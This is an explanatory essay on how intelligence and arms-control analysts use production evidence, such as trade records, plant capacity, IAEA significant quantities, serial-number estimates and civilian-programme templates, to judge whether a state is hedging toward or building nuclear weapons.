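# Using production indicators to tell whether an actor is building a strategic capability or hedging

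## What production evidence can say about intent

Intelligence and arms-control analysts try to infer the purpose of an actor, usually a state, from the materials it buys, the machine tools it imports and the plants it builds. This is difficult because many of these inputs have more than one use. Carbon fibre is used in aircraft and in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and, at far higher levels of enrichment, forms the core of a bomb. Customs records, satellite photographs and site visits can reveal much of what an actor buys and builds, but only its leaders can know the purpose, and they may have reasons to misdescribe it or may not have settled on one.

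The stakes are highest when the product could be a strategic capability, meaning a military or technological capability large enough to change the balance of power between states. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and most of the method comes from work on them. Analysts use production indicators, which are observable facts about materials, parts, machines, plants or output that bear on what an actor is making and why. Many involve dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. An indicator's value depends partly on the technology's distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian one) and its integration (how deeply it reaches into an actor's wider military and civilian economy).

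### Four explanations

A country that has opened a uranium enrichment plant may want only fuel for its power stations, which is civilian use only. If running the plant also gives it skills and stocks that would help it build a bomb sooner, it has latency, meaning capability gained as a by-product of other work, with no plan to turn it into a weapon. The country may instead be hedging, which means deliberately acquiring the means to build a weapon later while holding back from building it now. Or it may be building, which means carrying out a decision to acquire the finished capability.

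A latent state differs from a state with a purely civilian programme in capability. Neither wants a weapon, but the latent state could make one sooner. A hedging state differs from a latent one in purpose, and the two may own identical machines. A hedger becomes a builder by making a decision, which may leave no physical trace until somebody acts on it. Production evidence is therefore most direct when the question is whether a civilian programme has created latent capability, because the answer depends on machines and materials. It is much less direct evidence of purpose, because the analyst has to reason from what the actor has bought to why anyone would want it.

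An indicator helps distinguish between competing explanations only if they predict it to different degrees. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. For a modest enrichment plant, the ratio between civilian use and hedging may be close to one, because either purpose would lead a state to build it. Converting uranium or plutonium into metal is more informative. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) lists it among the activities that have few legitimate peaceful uses, although no treaty forbids it.

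Latency alone is weak evidence of ambition, because so many states have it. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024) calls it in some sense the default condition of modern geopolitics, since almost any reasonably sophisticated country could make a nuclear weapon if it really wanted to. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons and another 32 that have at some time had latent capacity. On those figures, fewer than one in four of the states that could have pursued nuclear weapons obtained them. But that rate is a poor basis for predicting the next case. *Never Say Never Again*, an earlier article by Levite, credits the restraint primarily to a political climate that the United States created, and a state that has stopped trusting American protection faces a different choice.

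### The continuum from latency to a weapon

Writers on nuclear policy often use "latency" and "hedging" interchangeably. In July 2026, Levite and Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sought to distinguish the terms and placed them on a scale that combines time with technical progress. In the table below, "fissile material" means uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

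| Status | Rough time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than two years | General technical capacity with no weapons orientation |
| Hedging | More than six months | A deliberate option that it can still reverse |
| Threshold | Three to six months | A programme for fissile material, basic weaponization and delivery |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate parts for a crude first weapon, with improvised delivery |
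| Weapons almost ready for delivery | Hours to days | Cores and explosive packages, still apart from each other and from delivery vehicles |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Assembled warheads on delivery vehicles |

All the times are rough estimates. To explain the first three rows, Levite and Dalton compare the state to a mountaineer. On the easy lower slopes, nobody can tell people out for a walk from people bound for the summit. The first cliffs require equipment and skill, so anyone there has prepared for them but can still turn back without losing much. The threshold is a base camp just below the peak. A climber can stay there, but it is expensive and exposed, and others may try to force the climber up or down.

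Threshold status is the most advanced form of hedging, in which a state could complete the capability within months of deciding to. The state needs fissile material, weaponization (the work that turns the material into a usable weapon) and a delivery vehicle. It also needs at least the beginnings of militarization, which means preparing armed forces, doctrine, bases and command systems to hold and use the weapon. Levite and Dalton add a political strategy for keeping the option open and getting something in return for it. States can advance on these at different rates. One may have a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium but have done little work on a warhead, while another has missiles and a weapon design but lacks the fissile material.

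The times in the table are easy to confuse with breakout time, the estimated time from a decision to build until enough critical material for one weapon exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Breakout time is widely used because fissile material is a bottleneck and the part of a programme that outsiders can most easily see and count. But it ends once the material exists, whereas the three to six months at the threshold also include building a working explosive device. A warhead that a missile can carry may take longer still.

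A larger difficulty with the scale is that capability and intent rise together along it, whereas in real cases a state can have one without the other. Japan has had the means to separate plutonium since the 1970s and, by Levite and Dalton's estimate, could probably develop weapons within months. Judged only by the time it would need, Japan would be at the threshold, yet they find little public evidence of an active plan. Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, considers the same plutonium and Japan's civilian missile programme, and gives the country as an example of hedging. Ford describes its latency as relatively advanced. None of them disputes that Japan has the hardware, but they differ over its purpose.

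South Africa is the opposite case, because it was fairly clear where its program was heading while its capability was still incomplete. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. It later acquired a handful of weapons. Even a test site can be misleading, though, since Brazil prepared two test shafts but never used them and acquired no weapons. Analysts therefore need to estimate separately how soon an actor could complete a capability and whether it intends to.

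### What each mistake costs

If a state is hedging and its rivals conclude that it is building, they may impose sanctions, sabotage the programme or bomb it, as Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Levite and Dalton warn that such action can speed a programme up or harden a decision to go past the threshold, so the misreading can lead a hedging state to build.

The reverse mistake, taking a builder for a hedger, makes strategic surprise more likely, meaning that a capability appears or is used unexpectedly and others have too little time to respond. If a state needs only three to six months from decision to device, foreign governments could spend most of that time arguing over whether it had decided to build. Ignoring a hedger also carries a risk, because a hedger that wants its option to count in negotiations may do more until others take the programme seriously.

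Levite and Dalton find that officials tend to procrastinate, partly in the hope that the uncertainty will clear. They cite American deliberations over China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and 1960s and over North Korea's from the late 1980s. There is some case for waiting when the state is hedging, since most leaders who took steps toward the nuclear threshold eventually stopped. If the state is building a capability, however, waiting uses up the months in which pressure might still have worked. The decision to wait therefore depends on whether the state is hedging or building, which is what officials are waiting to find out.

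Correctly judging whether an actor is building a capability or hedging does not guarantee a good outcome. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who wrote the essay's foreword, describes Iraq as a failure by the intelligence agencies and North Korea as a failure by policymakers.

### Why intent is harder to observe than capability

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count centrifuges, but they have no comparable way to measure intent. Often there is no secret plan for a spy to find, because leaders have not decided whether to build a bomb. A threshold strategy appeals to some leaders because it lets them put off that decision. It also suits a divided government, since supporters of a bomb can tell themselves that it is within reach and opponents can tell themselves that nobody is making one. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but, according to Levite and Dalton, probably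 decided to manufacture weapons only in the late 1980s or early 1990s, so an analyst in 1980 may have had no decision to detect.

The aims of a nuclear programme can also shift, because it can outlast the government that started it and the next leader may want something else from it. Technical staff sometimes go further than officials have authorised. Work can begin before any formal decision, or after a tacit one that leaders keep off the record to avoid a backlash. Leaders also do not always understand their own programmes. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible, so even a perfect record of what he believed would have given foreign analysts a false timetable.

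Deception, which can involve display as well as concealment, makes intent harder still to judge. A builder has obvious reasons to look civilian, but other states have wanted to attract notice, and a conspicuous programme may be an attempt to secure a bargain. Italy drew American attention to the nuclear weapons work it was undertaking with France and Germany, and eventually gained a part in NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement in return for opting out. Levite and Dalton cautiously interpret this as a case of leaders moving toward a weapon to invite an offer to stop.

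Davis expected that once high-leverage capabilities were widely within reach, understanding intentions would offer "the last remaining hope" of dissuading or deterring decisions to make weapons. Ford likewise sees prevention as now more a political problem of influencing decisions than a technical problem of denying equipment. Levite and Dalton agree that motives matter more as a state gets closer to a weapon, but they expect intelligence about leaders' thinking to be less reliable than observable signs. They want intelligence collection to cover weaponization, delivery vehicles and militarization as well as fissile material.

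An indicator helps distinguish a builder from a hedger only if one is more likely than the other to show it. Near the nuclear threshold, both will have the enrichment plant and the uranium, so neither fact helps much. Work on weapon components or command systems might, but it is harder to monitor because the IAEA's nonproliferation mandate covers fissile materials and associated activities, and no other international body has a standing mandate to assess the rest.

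Even if an actor has not decided what it intends to do, production evidence can still show which options it has created, how quickly it could act on them, and whether it has paid for things that a civilian programme would not need.

### Where the question came from

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of the atom, accepted that no guard force could stop a country from seizing the peaceful nuclear plants on its own soil. As Ford recounts, it relied instead on other countries having similar plants, so that a seizure would bring no lasting advantage.

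Twelve years later, *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) approached the question through a survey of industry. Using only public information, engineers and scientists assessed whether inspectors could usefully watch the production of each main component of a long-range missile. They assumed the violation would be a secret force of 200 to 400 large missiles, which Melman estimated would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour.

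Some items and activities would be much easier for inspectors to detect than others. Accurate guidance required gyroscopes and accelerometers, instruments that sense direction and changes in motion, with some components machined to millionths of an inch. Few factories could do such work, so inspectors would know where to look. Guidance computers would be harder to trace because a manufacturer could assemble them from parts sold in well-stocked radio shops. Most missile fuels were ordinary commercial products. Research on biological weapons used much the same equipment and staff as medical research, but large-scale production would need distinctive facilities for safe handling and waste. One contributor, the engineer Bruno Boley, thought it unrealistic to expect any single item to reveal a secret programme. He thought proof would have to come from many discoveries taken together.

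Melman also recognised that an indicator can lose its value. The high-precision gyroscope, for example, would become conventional equipment if airliners came to need more precise guidance. The study assumed an agreement that prohibited the weapons altogether, so finding the production line would nearly prove a violation. Analysts today often have no such agreement to rely on. A hedger may be breaking no rule, so finding its plant would still leave its purpose in dispute.

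The idea of strategic latency extended the question beyond nuclear technology. By 2011, Davis, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had used the term for a condition in which technologies that could provide military or economic advantage remain untapped, and had asked what would indicate that such capacity was about to become a weapon. The laboratory's book *Strategic Latency and World Politics* followed in 2014. That October, participants in a Wilson Center workshop in Washington argued that nuclear latency was a special case of the broader idea, but disagreed over whether it needed a precise definition. After a day of debate at the center, the scholar Jon Lindsay remarked that there seemed to be almost as many definitions of "latency" as of what counts as a "domain". These differences can confuse readers, since Davis describes hedging as an intentional form of latency, whereas Levite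 and Dalton use "latency" only for capability that accumulates without a plan.

In a later Livermore volume, *Strategic Latency*, Davis and Nacht (2018) treat the matter as a problem of warning, of how to know whether adversaries will exploit technologies that also serve civilian well-being. Outside the nuclear field, possession of the equipment is an even poorer guide to intent. Davis observed that latent capability is more widespread in chemistry and biology than in nuclear technology because the civilian uses are so pervasive, yet only a handful of countries are known to have made biological weapons. New technologies also tend to come from private companies, so there may be no government plant for an analyst to find.

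## Mapping the production steps and measuring output

Analysts can infer little from a shipment of carbon fibre alone. Its significance depends on what the buyer would have to do with it, and what else the buyer would need, to make a weapon. Analysts therefore start by mapping the production process. They use the map to decide which facts are worth collecting and, later, to estimate how much an actor could produce and how soon.

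### Breaking a technology into steps

An analyst can map the production steps by starting from the finished product and working backwards. The map shows what has to come before final assembly: the tests the product has to pass, its components, the machines that make them, the materials those machines shape, and the skills people need at every stage. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, may contain thousands of gas centrifuges, each with a rotor that spins very fast. Some manufacturers make the rotor from carbon fibre, which a filament-winding machine lays into shape. The analyst can stop once the inputs become too common to trace.

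The analyst next marks which steps the actor could avoid. A step is necessary if every route to the product goes through it, and replaceable if an alternative exists. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) uses the centrifuge rotor as an example. Manufacturers can make it from carbon fibre or from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so neither material is necessary for centrifuge enrichment. Fissile material, by contrast, is necessary for any nuclear weapon.

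The time needed to build a weapon also depends on how the production steps fit together. A state has to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel before it can turn the plutonium into metal, so these steps are sequential and their durations add up. It can work on the weapon's non-nuclear parts while it produces the core, in which case the slower of the two determines when both are ready. Uranium and plutonium are alternative routes to a core, so the earliest date for a core depends on the quicker route.

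Suppose a state could obtain fissile material in 12 months by one route or 20 by another, the rest of the weapon would meanwhile take 9 months, and final assembly would take one more. The earliest completion is then max(min(12, 20), 9) + 1 = 13 months. Equipment that cut the 9 months to 5 would not change that total, but equipment that cut the 12 months to 10 would shorten it by two months. Purchases of the same size can therefore have very different effects, depending on which step they speed up.

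Finally, the analyst records how widely civilian industry performs the same step. The gyroscopes and radio-shop computers in Melman's missile study were at opposite ends of this scale. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, is between them, because the nuclear power industry uses it in large amounts but few other industries need it.

### Choosing what to watch

Nobody can monitor every step, so analysts choose a few watch points. Ideally, a watch point is a step that the actor cannot bypass and outsiders can see. It comes early enough to leave time for a response, and it has few civilian users, so finding it suggests a military purpose. The table below applies these tests to part of the route to a nuclear weapon.

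| Step | Necessary? | Visible? | Early? | Few civilian users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining uranium | No, imports can replace it | Yes, often by satellite | Very | No |
| Buying carbon fibre or maraging steel | No, each can replace the other | Partly, in trade records | Yes | No |
| Enriching uranium or separating plutonium | One or the other, unless the state imports fissile material | Often | Midway | Some |
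| Converting the material to metal | Yes | Rarely without inspectors | Late | Very few |
| Assembling the weapon | Yes | Rarely | Last | None |

No row in the table passes every test. The early steps leave plenty of time to respond, but they have so many civilian uses that they reveal little about purpose. The last steps are nearly unambiguous, but they leave little time and are hard to see. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that weaponization can take place in small laboratories, whereas enrichment and plutonium separation usually involve large plants or detectable emissions. Most nuclear monitoring takes place at the middle steps, which are a compromise between these extremes.

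An analyst can sometimes improve a poor watch point by moving one level up the map, such as from a material to the part made from it. An analyst who tracks carbon fibre will miss a manufacturer that makes centrifuge rotors from steel, but every centrifuge needs a rotor. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for monitoring at this level, in the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

### The IAEA's Physical Model

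The best-known map of this kind is the IAEA's Physical Model, which agency staff and experts from member states drafted in the late 1990s. It grew out of a reform programme that the agency began in 1993, after learning that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme that inspectors had mostly missed. The Physical Model is closer to an encyclopaedia than to a simulation. Each volume covers one step of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of industrial processes that produces and handles nuclear fuel, and each chapter covers one way of carrying out that step. Each process has a list of indicators, divided into equipment, materials and techniques.

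Reed and Feldman describe several uses for it. If a state declares a small research facility, inspectors can check whether the amount of equipment they find is consistent with one. Trade analysts can learn what a dual-use component looks like before they consult a specialist. The lists also supply search terms, but these need careful translation because the word for a nuclear reactor in some languages is closer to the English "pile".

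Each indicator has a grade of strong, medium or weak, but published accounts define the grades differently. According to Reed and Feldman, they reflect specificity, or how particular an indicator is to one step of the fuel cycle. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues call an indicator strong if it is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, medium if it is necessary but not sufficient, and weak if it is neither.

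That leaves no grade for an indicator that is sufficient but not necessary. A finished carbon-fibre centrifuge rotor is close to such an indicator. Finding one would almost prove that somebody was working on centrifuges, but not finding one would prove very little, because the rotors might be steel.

Likelihood ratios make the difference clearer. Suppose inspectors would find such a rotor in 30% of states with a centrifuge programme and in 0.1% of states without one. Finding the rotor would multiply the odds of a programme by 300, while not finding it would reduce them by only about 30%. Suppose also that every state with a programme has a certain common machine, as do half of all other states. Finding the machine would only double the odds, but establishing that a state had none would rule out a programme. Analysts therefore need separate grades for how specific an indicator is and how necessary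 it is.

Reed and Feldman propose fixing this by rating necessity separately. They would also rate general nuclear relevance, which would help with uranium hexafluoride. Several processes use the gas, so its presence does not identify any one of them, but an inspector who found it unexpectedly would always want to know why it was there.

Reed and Feldman also criticize the Physical Model for mostly describing plants that already operate at industrial scale. A filament-winding machine makes parts for centrifuges, so it would not be on the floor of a working enrichment plant, and its importance depends on whether the state is still building. They want the model to cover research, construction, operation and shutdown in order. This would particularly help in judging a hedger, which may do much research and construction without ever moving to full production.

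### From a list of steps to a path

The IAEA uses the Physical Model in acquisition path analysis to identify how a state could obtain material for a weapon. In one example from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, separates the plutonium in a declared facility without reporting it, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location. Every path ends when the state has enough material in metal form for one weapon, by the agency's measure.

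Renda and colleagues set out the agency's procedure in four stages. Analysts first gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities. They then identify the technically plausible paths, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long each path would take. A path counts as plausible if the state could complete it within five years. The results help the agency decide where to inspect, how often and how thoroughly.

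The glossary specifies that acquisition path analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention". Two states with the same plants and skills would have the same paths, even if one had never considered a weapon and the other had a secret order to build one. This protects the IAEA from accusations of bias and lets its inspectors plan their work without first settling a political question. It also means that a short path is a measure of latency, which many states have.

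Renda and colleagues consider the time estimate the hardest part, because it depends on the state's abilities as well as the difficulty of the task. A step that takes an experienced nuclear industry a few months might take a newcomer years. The five-year test depends on a preliminary version of the same estimate. If analysts underestimate a state's engineers at that stage, they may exclude a path before anyone has examined it closely.

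### Why fissile material became the standard measure

Fissile material meets the tests for a watch point well enough because it is a bottleneck that outsiders can see and count. IAEA (2014) guidance accordingly kept nuclear material accounting "at the core of safeguards implementation", with most effort going to the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle.

The unit of measurement is the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the same amounts that mark the end of breakout time. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing. The uranium figure counts only uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. One significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kilograms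 at 20%, the lowest level that counts as highly enriched.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a bomb can be made with less material than these figures, which people often mistake for the minimum. Moore also points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. A state with 40 kilograms of plutonium therefore has five significant quantities by the IAEA's standard and ten by the department's. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so adopting the lower figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change sensitive among its members.

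The form of the material matters as well as the amount. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from pure compounds such as oxides would take 1 to 3 weeks, and starting from irradiated fuel would take 1 to 3 months. For uranium below 20% enrichment, the estimate is 3 to 12 months. A state can therefore shorten its route to a weapon by converting material it already has, for example from oxide to metal.

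These times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also leave out transport and final assembly. The agency chose these assumptions so that its inspectors would not arrive too late, and the times are poor forecasts for a state that has not done the other work. The measure does not cover weapon design, missiles, military planning or the decision to build.

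### When there is no official list

Nuclear analysts have lists of sensitive items from decades of treaties and export controls, but for most other technologies someone must first draw up a list. In *Comparative Analysis of U.S. and PRC Efforts to Advance Critical Military Technology*, Harting, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) developed a method for doing so at RAND, an American research organisation. They designed it to compare American and Chinese work on hypersonic weapons, directed energy, biotechnology, quantum science and cyberspace.

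The researchers first establish why each country wants the technology for military use, how its armed forces define it, and which current or planned programmes fit that definition. They then identify the critical technology elements, which are the components or systems the technology needs to become a fully operational capability. Finally, they assess how far each country has got and where it is having trouble. Because the elements depend on the capability each military has in mind, the two countries can have different lists for the same technology.

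Harting and colleagues measure progress using scientific publications, patents and market shares, together with interviews and workshops with specialists. The specialists can point out differences that don't show in the totals. For instance, China and the United States are both leaders in quantum technology, but experts put China ahead in communications and the United States ahead in computing. Later parts of the method cover whether another system could do the same job, whether industry could produce enough units, and whether production depends on foreign technology or materials.

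This approach is much easier to extend to a new field than the Physical Model, but its grades would be less useful for inferring purpose. By definition, a critical technology element is necessary, but it need not be specific to weapons. The method also starts from a military goal that the researchers can look up in strategy documents. An analyst trying to find out whether an actor has such a goal would also have to assess each element's civilian uses, which are very extensive for AI chips.

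### Where the data come from

Trade and procurement records can reveal purchases of materials and equipment before a plant exists. Their value depends partly on what a state already has to report. A state with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access and more information, declares much of its nuclear research and some of its equipment trade. Renda and colleagues find that open sources then serve mainly to check the declarations. Without such an agreement, open sources are the main evidence on research, equipment imports and uranium mines.

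Satellite images help analysts monitor mines, compare declared sites with their plans and examine suspected sites. They are less reliable for small plants, which may be very difficult to observe before they start operating. Scientific and technical publications can show what a country's researchers know how to do, but this evidence is uneven because engineers in industry have little reason to publish. Renda and colleagues consider verified state declarations far more valuable than any open source for spotting the diversion of declared material.

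Sampling requires inspectors to enter a plant, but it can test a declaration directly. They wipe surfaces and send the swipes to a laboratory, which looks for traces of nuclear material. The mix of isotopes in uranium depends on how far it has been enriched, so a few particles can contradict an operator's claim to have made only reactor fuel.

Parts recovered from weapons show what a manufacturer depends on. Damien Spleeters's *Beyond Tracing*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a 2023 investigation of one of the first Russian-made copies of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 attack drone. The drone's satellite navigation unit contained a foreign chip. Investigators knew how many navigation modules had reached the Russian supply network, so they could estimate when the stock would run out and Russia would need a replacement.

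Spleeters proposes that governments make a "substitution assessment" whenever they identify a critical part. It would cover which other products could do the same job, who makes them, and what purchases would suggest that buyers had started looking for substitutes. The assessment applies the distinction between necessary and replaceable steps to a supply chain as it changes. Recovered parts become available only after someone has built and used the weapon, so they help estimate future output but do little to reveal a hedge.

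### Does AI help detection or concealment more?

Allison and Herzog conclude that detection probably has the advantage today but could lose it within a few years if AI advances quickly. Companies improve general-purpose models for commercial reasons, and the same models may replace some of the expertise a weapons programme needs. AI also helps detection, for example by searching satellite images and finding unusual patterns in trade data. But monitoring agencies tend to improve in steps, often after a crisis, and can take years to adopt a promising tool.

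Allison and Herzog explore this with a simple model. They give the technologies that help a secret programme a starting score of 20 and those that help detection a starting score of 50. The first score grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while the second rises by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. The chance of detecting a programme falls as the first score overtakes the second, though never below 10%. They assume an average of one secret attempt to build a weapon every 20 years.

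If the technologies that help a secret programme double every three years, the model gives a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt within a decade. The chance is 23% if they double every 25 months and 33% if they double every seven months. Investing in three larger and earlier improvements in detection would reduce these figures to 0.3%, 12% and 32%, so the investment is very effective in the slowest case and nearly useless in the fastest. The chances are higher if states also become more willing to try as detection weakens, reaching 76% in the fastest case, or 59% with the investment.

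The percentages deserve little confidence. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores to represent a general view that detection is ahead, and they present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction. Comparing the scenarios is more useful. The slowest scenario assumes that AI models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. Models have since gone well beyond that in mathematics and programming, so the faster scenarios now deserve more attention.

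Even in those cases, the model's ceiling reflects physical limits on producing material. If AI can supply expertise, a shortage of trained specialists will become weaker evidence that a state is far from a weapon, but the state will still need uranium or plutonium.

### Counting German tanks

Once analysts have chosen a step to watch, they may be able to measure its output from a small sample. The classic example is the Allied estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. If a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures a few at random, the factory must have made at least as many tanks as the highest number captured. Analysts can estimate how many more it made from the spacing of the numbers.

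*The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the standard estimator, which is equivalent to

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

where N is the total number of tanks, m is the highest serial number in the sample and k is the number of tanks in the sample. The reasoning is short. Up to and including m there are m − k numbers that nobody has seen, spread over k gaps, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. The formula adds one average gap to the highest number. In repeated random samples the highest number averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1), and putting this into the formula in place of m gives exactly N, so the estimate has no tendency to be too high or too low.

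Suppose the army captures five tanks, numbered 14, 37, 58, 81 and 95. Then m is 95, k is 5, and the estimate is 95 + 95/5 − 1 = 113 tanks. Five is a small sample, so the typical error is about 19 tanks. A total much above 170 is unlikely, because fewer than one in twenty samples from that many tanks would have no number above 95.

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how American analysts in London began with German tyres in early 1943 and moved on to tanks. They collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, many of them from captured log books and repair records. These numbers were hard to use because the Germans numbered each type of tank in blocks of 100 and started a new block for each new model, leaving some numbers unused. The analysts noticed that too many of the numbers came from the start of a block. Among Mark II tanks, 42%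 fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last. They used this pattern to estimate how many numbers were missing. Gearboxes were easier because their numbers ran in one or two unbroken series.

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie could compare the estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry under Albert Speer. The figures below are for monthly tank production.

| Month | Recorded by the ministry | Estimated from serial numbers | Estimated earlier by Allied intelligence |
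|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was almost 40% too high in the first case, but within about 10% in the other two. The earlier estimates were four to eight times the true figure. Analysts had based these on pre-war data, the equipment that German units were supposed to have, and contradictory reports from agents and prisoners. Because they could find a report to support almost any figure, they chose what seemed reasonable, and German propaganda had made very high output seem reasonable. In the 1950s, American analysts also overestimated Soviet bomber production.

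Mapping the production process let the analysts estimate output from a small sample. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted to know how many Panther tanks Germany was making and had only two to examine. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. About 20 of the tyres came from one manufacturer, and their highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds, which matches the analysts' figure. British wheel makers advised on how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944, close to the 276 shown in the records.

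This calculation depended on the factories using their moulds at full capacity. A similar assumption failed for the V-1 flying bomb. Analysts counted its components and estimated that Germany had produced 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but the true figure was probably no more than 6,000. The components existed, but a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly. When every component is necessary, the scarcest one limits output, and an estimate based on any other will be too high.

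Other mistakes came from the sample. The analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943, largely because field teams had neglected to record the guns' markings. One collector had a reputation for favoring Panther tanks. The first report on V-2 rockets missed more than 1,200 of them because the Germans had numbered their experimental rockets in a separate series.

The analysts also used the dates marked on equipment. When rumours suggested that Germany was running out of ammunition, they compared the day of manufacture on captured rounds with the day of capture. A short interval would have meant that troops were firing ammunition almost as soon as factories made it. For most types the interval was long, so stocks were adequate, and transport problems had caused the local shortages. The same comparison could help show whether an actor is using what it makes or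 stockpiling it.

The Allies did not need to infer what the tanks were for, because Germany was at war and a tank has no civilian version. An equally accurate count of centrifuges would show how much enriched uranium a plant could produce in a year, but not what the uranium was for. To judge that, an analyst has to compare the plant's output with what the civilian programme would need.

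## Testing the civilian explanation

A state that enriches uranium for nuclear power should have power stations or firm plans to build them. Its enrichment output should roughly match what their reactors use, and somebody should be preparing to turn the enriched uranium into fuel. Every civilian explanation implies details like these, and outsiders can check many of them without knowing anyone's intentions.

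Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues turned such checks into a general method in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (2017). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its 190 members to make nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define a nuclear weapon or the evidence that would show a state was making one. Their six-year project at the Carnegie Endowment addressed this gap by proposing a "firewall", a dividing line between weapons work and everything else. It sorts activities and whole programmes into green (peaceful), yellow (dual-use) and red (exclusively or strongly tied to weapons). Levite and Dalton, who both worked on the project, recommended its tools again in 2026 for judging states near the nuclear threshold.

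### The parts and the whole

The analyst begins with a single activity and asks whether its scale, sequence, specification and cost fit the stated purpose. An enrichment plant may be too big for the reactors it serves, or open years before they need fuel. A component may be more precise than any civilian customer would pay for. A project may cost far more than buying the same product abroad.

Dalton and colleagues give the example of neutron generators, devices that release bursts of neutrons. Oil companies use them to examine the rock around a well, but they can also help start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. If a state says its generators are for oil work, an analyst can compare their cost and timing precision with what that work requires. The analyst can also check for the investment, logistics and wells that a serious oil business needs.

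The next step is to compare the whole programme with a template of features that virtually all genuine nuclear power programmes share. These programmes have an independent safety regulator, formal licensing, and arrangements for liability, and they regularly publish details of their work. Governments have long checked individual activities in private, but Dalton and colleagues regard comparing whole programmes as their innovation.

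That comparison is useful because work that is indispensable for a bomb may also serve conventional weapons, science, or military nuclear projects other than weapons, as Levite (2014) pointed out in *Criteria for the Assessment of Undeclared Nuclear Weapons Development*. A state could therefore offer a passable excuse for each of ten activities, but it would find it much harder to make the ten excuses add up to a programme that anyone would actually run.

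### The five Cs

The IAEA judges states' declarations on correctness (whether they match what inspectors find) and completeness (whether they leave nothing out). Dalton and colleagues add compatibility, cohesion and consistency, and call the full set the five Cs.

Compatibility is how well an activity fits its stated purpose, including in its scale, timing and economic rationale. Consistency is how far the programme has the usual features of civilian programmes, such as proper arrangements for safety, security, the environment and liability. Cohesion is how far separate activities connect into a known route to a weapon.

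High cohesion is a warning sign, whereas high marks on the other four are reassuring. Many countries have scattered dual-use work. One might have a university group modelling shock waves, a company making fast electrical switches and an army laboratory testing explosives, with no contact between them. If the three shared a budget and a timetable, they would look far more like parts of one project.

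A programme can also pass the IAEA's two tests and fail the others. In *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, Carlson warns of "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state declares its enrichment plant and admits inspectors but keeps the option of using the plant for weapons later. Its declarations would be correct and complete. Carlson thinks the lack of a sensible customer for the plant's output may be the only visible sign that the state is hedging.

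### What a cover story leaves out

A producer of medical isotopes has to satisfy demanding civilian customers, so it needs quality control, certification, distributors and some way of covering its liability if a product harms a patient. A weapons programme that uses isotopes as a cover story needs none of these, and providing them would take money and staff from weapons work. Dalton and colleagues therefore treat the absence of normal civilian features as important evidence against the civilian explanation.

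The lack of any arrangement to make fuel can be stronger evidence of a cover programme than the presence of centrifuges. Suppose that 95% of genuine civilian enrichment programmes arrange for someone to make the fuel, but only 30% of cover programmes do. Finding no such arrangement would give a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.05, which multiplies the odds of a cover programme by 14. Finding centrifuges would not change the odds, because both kinds of programme have them.

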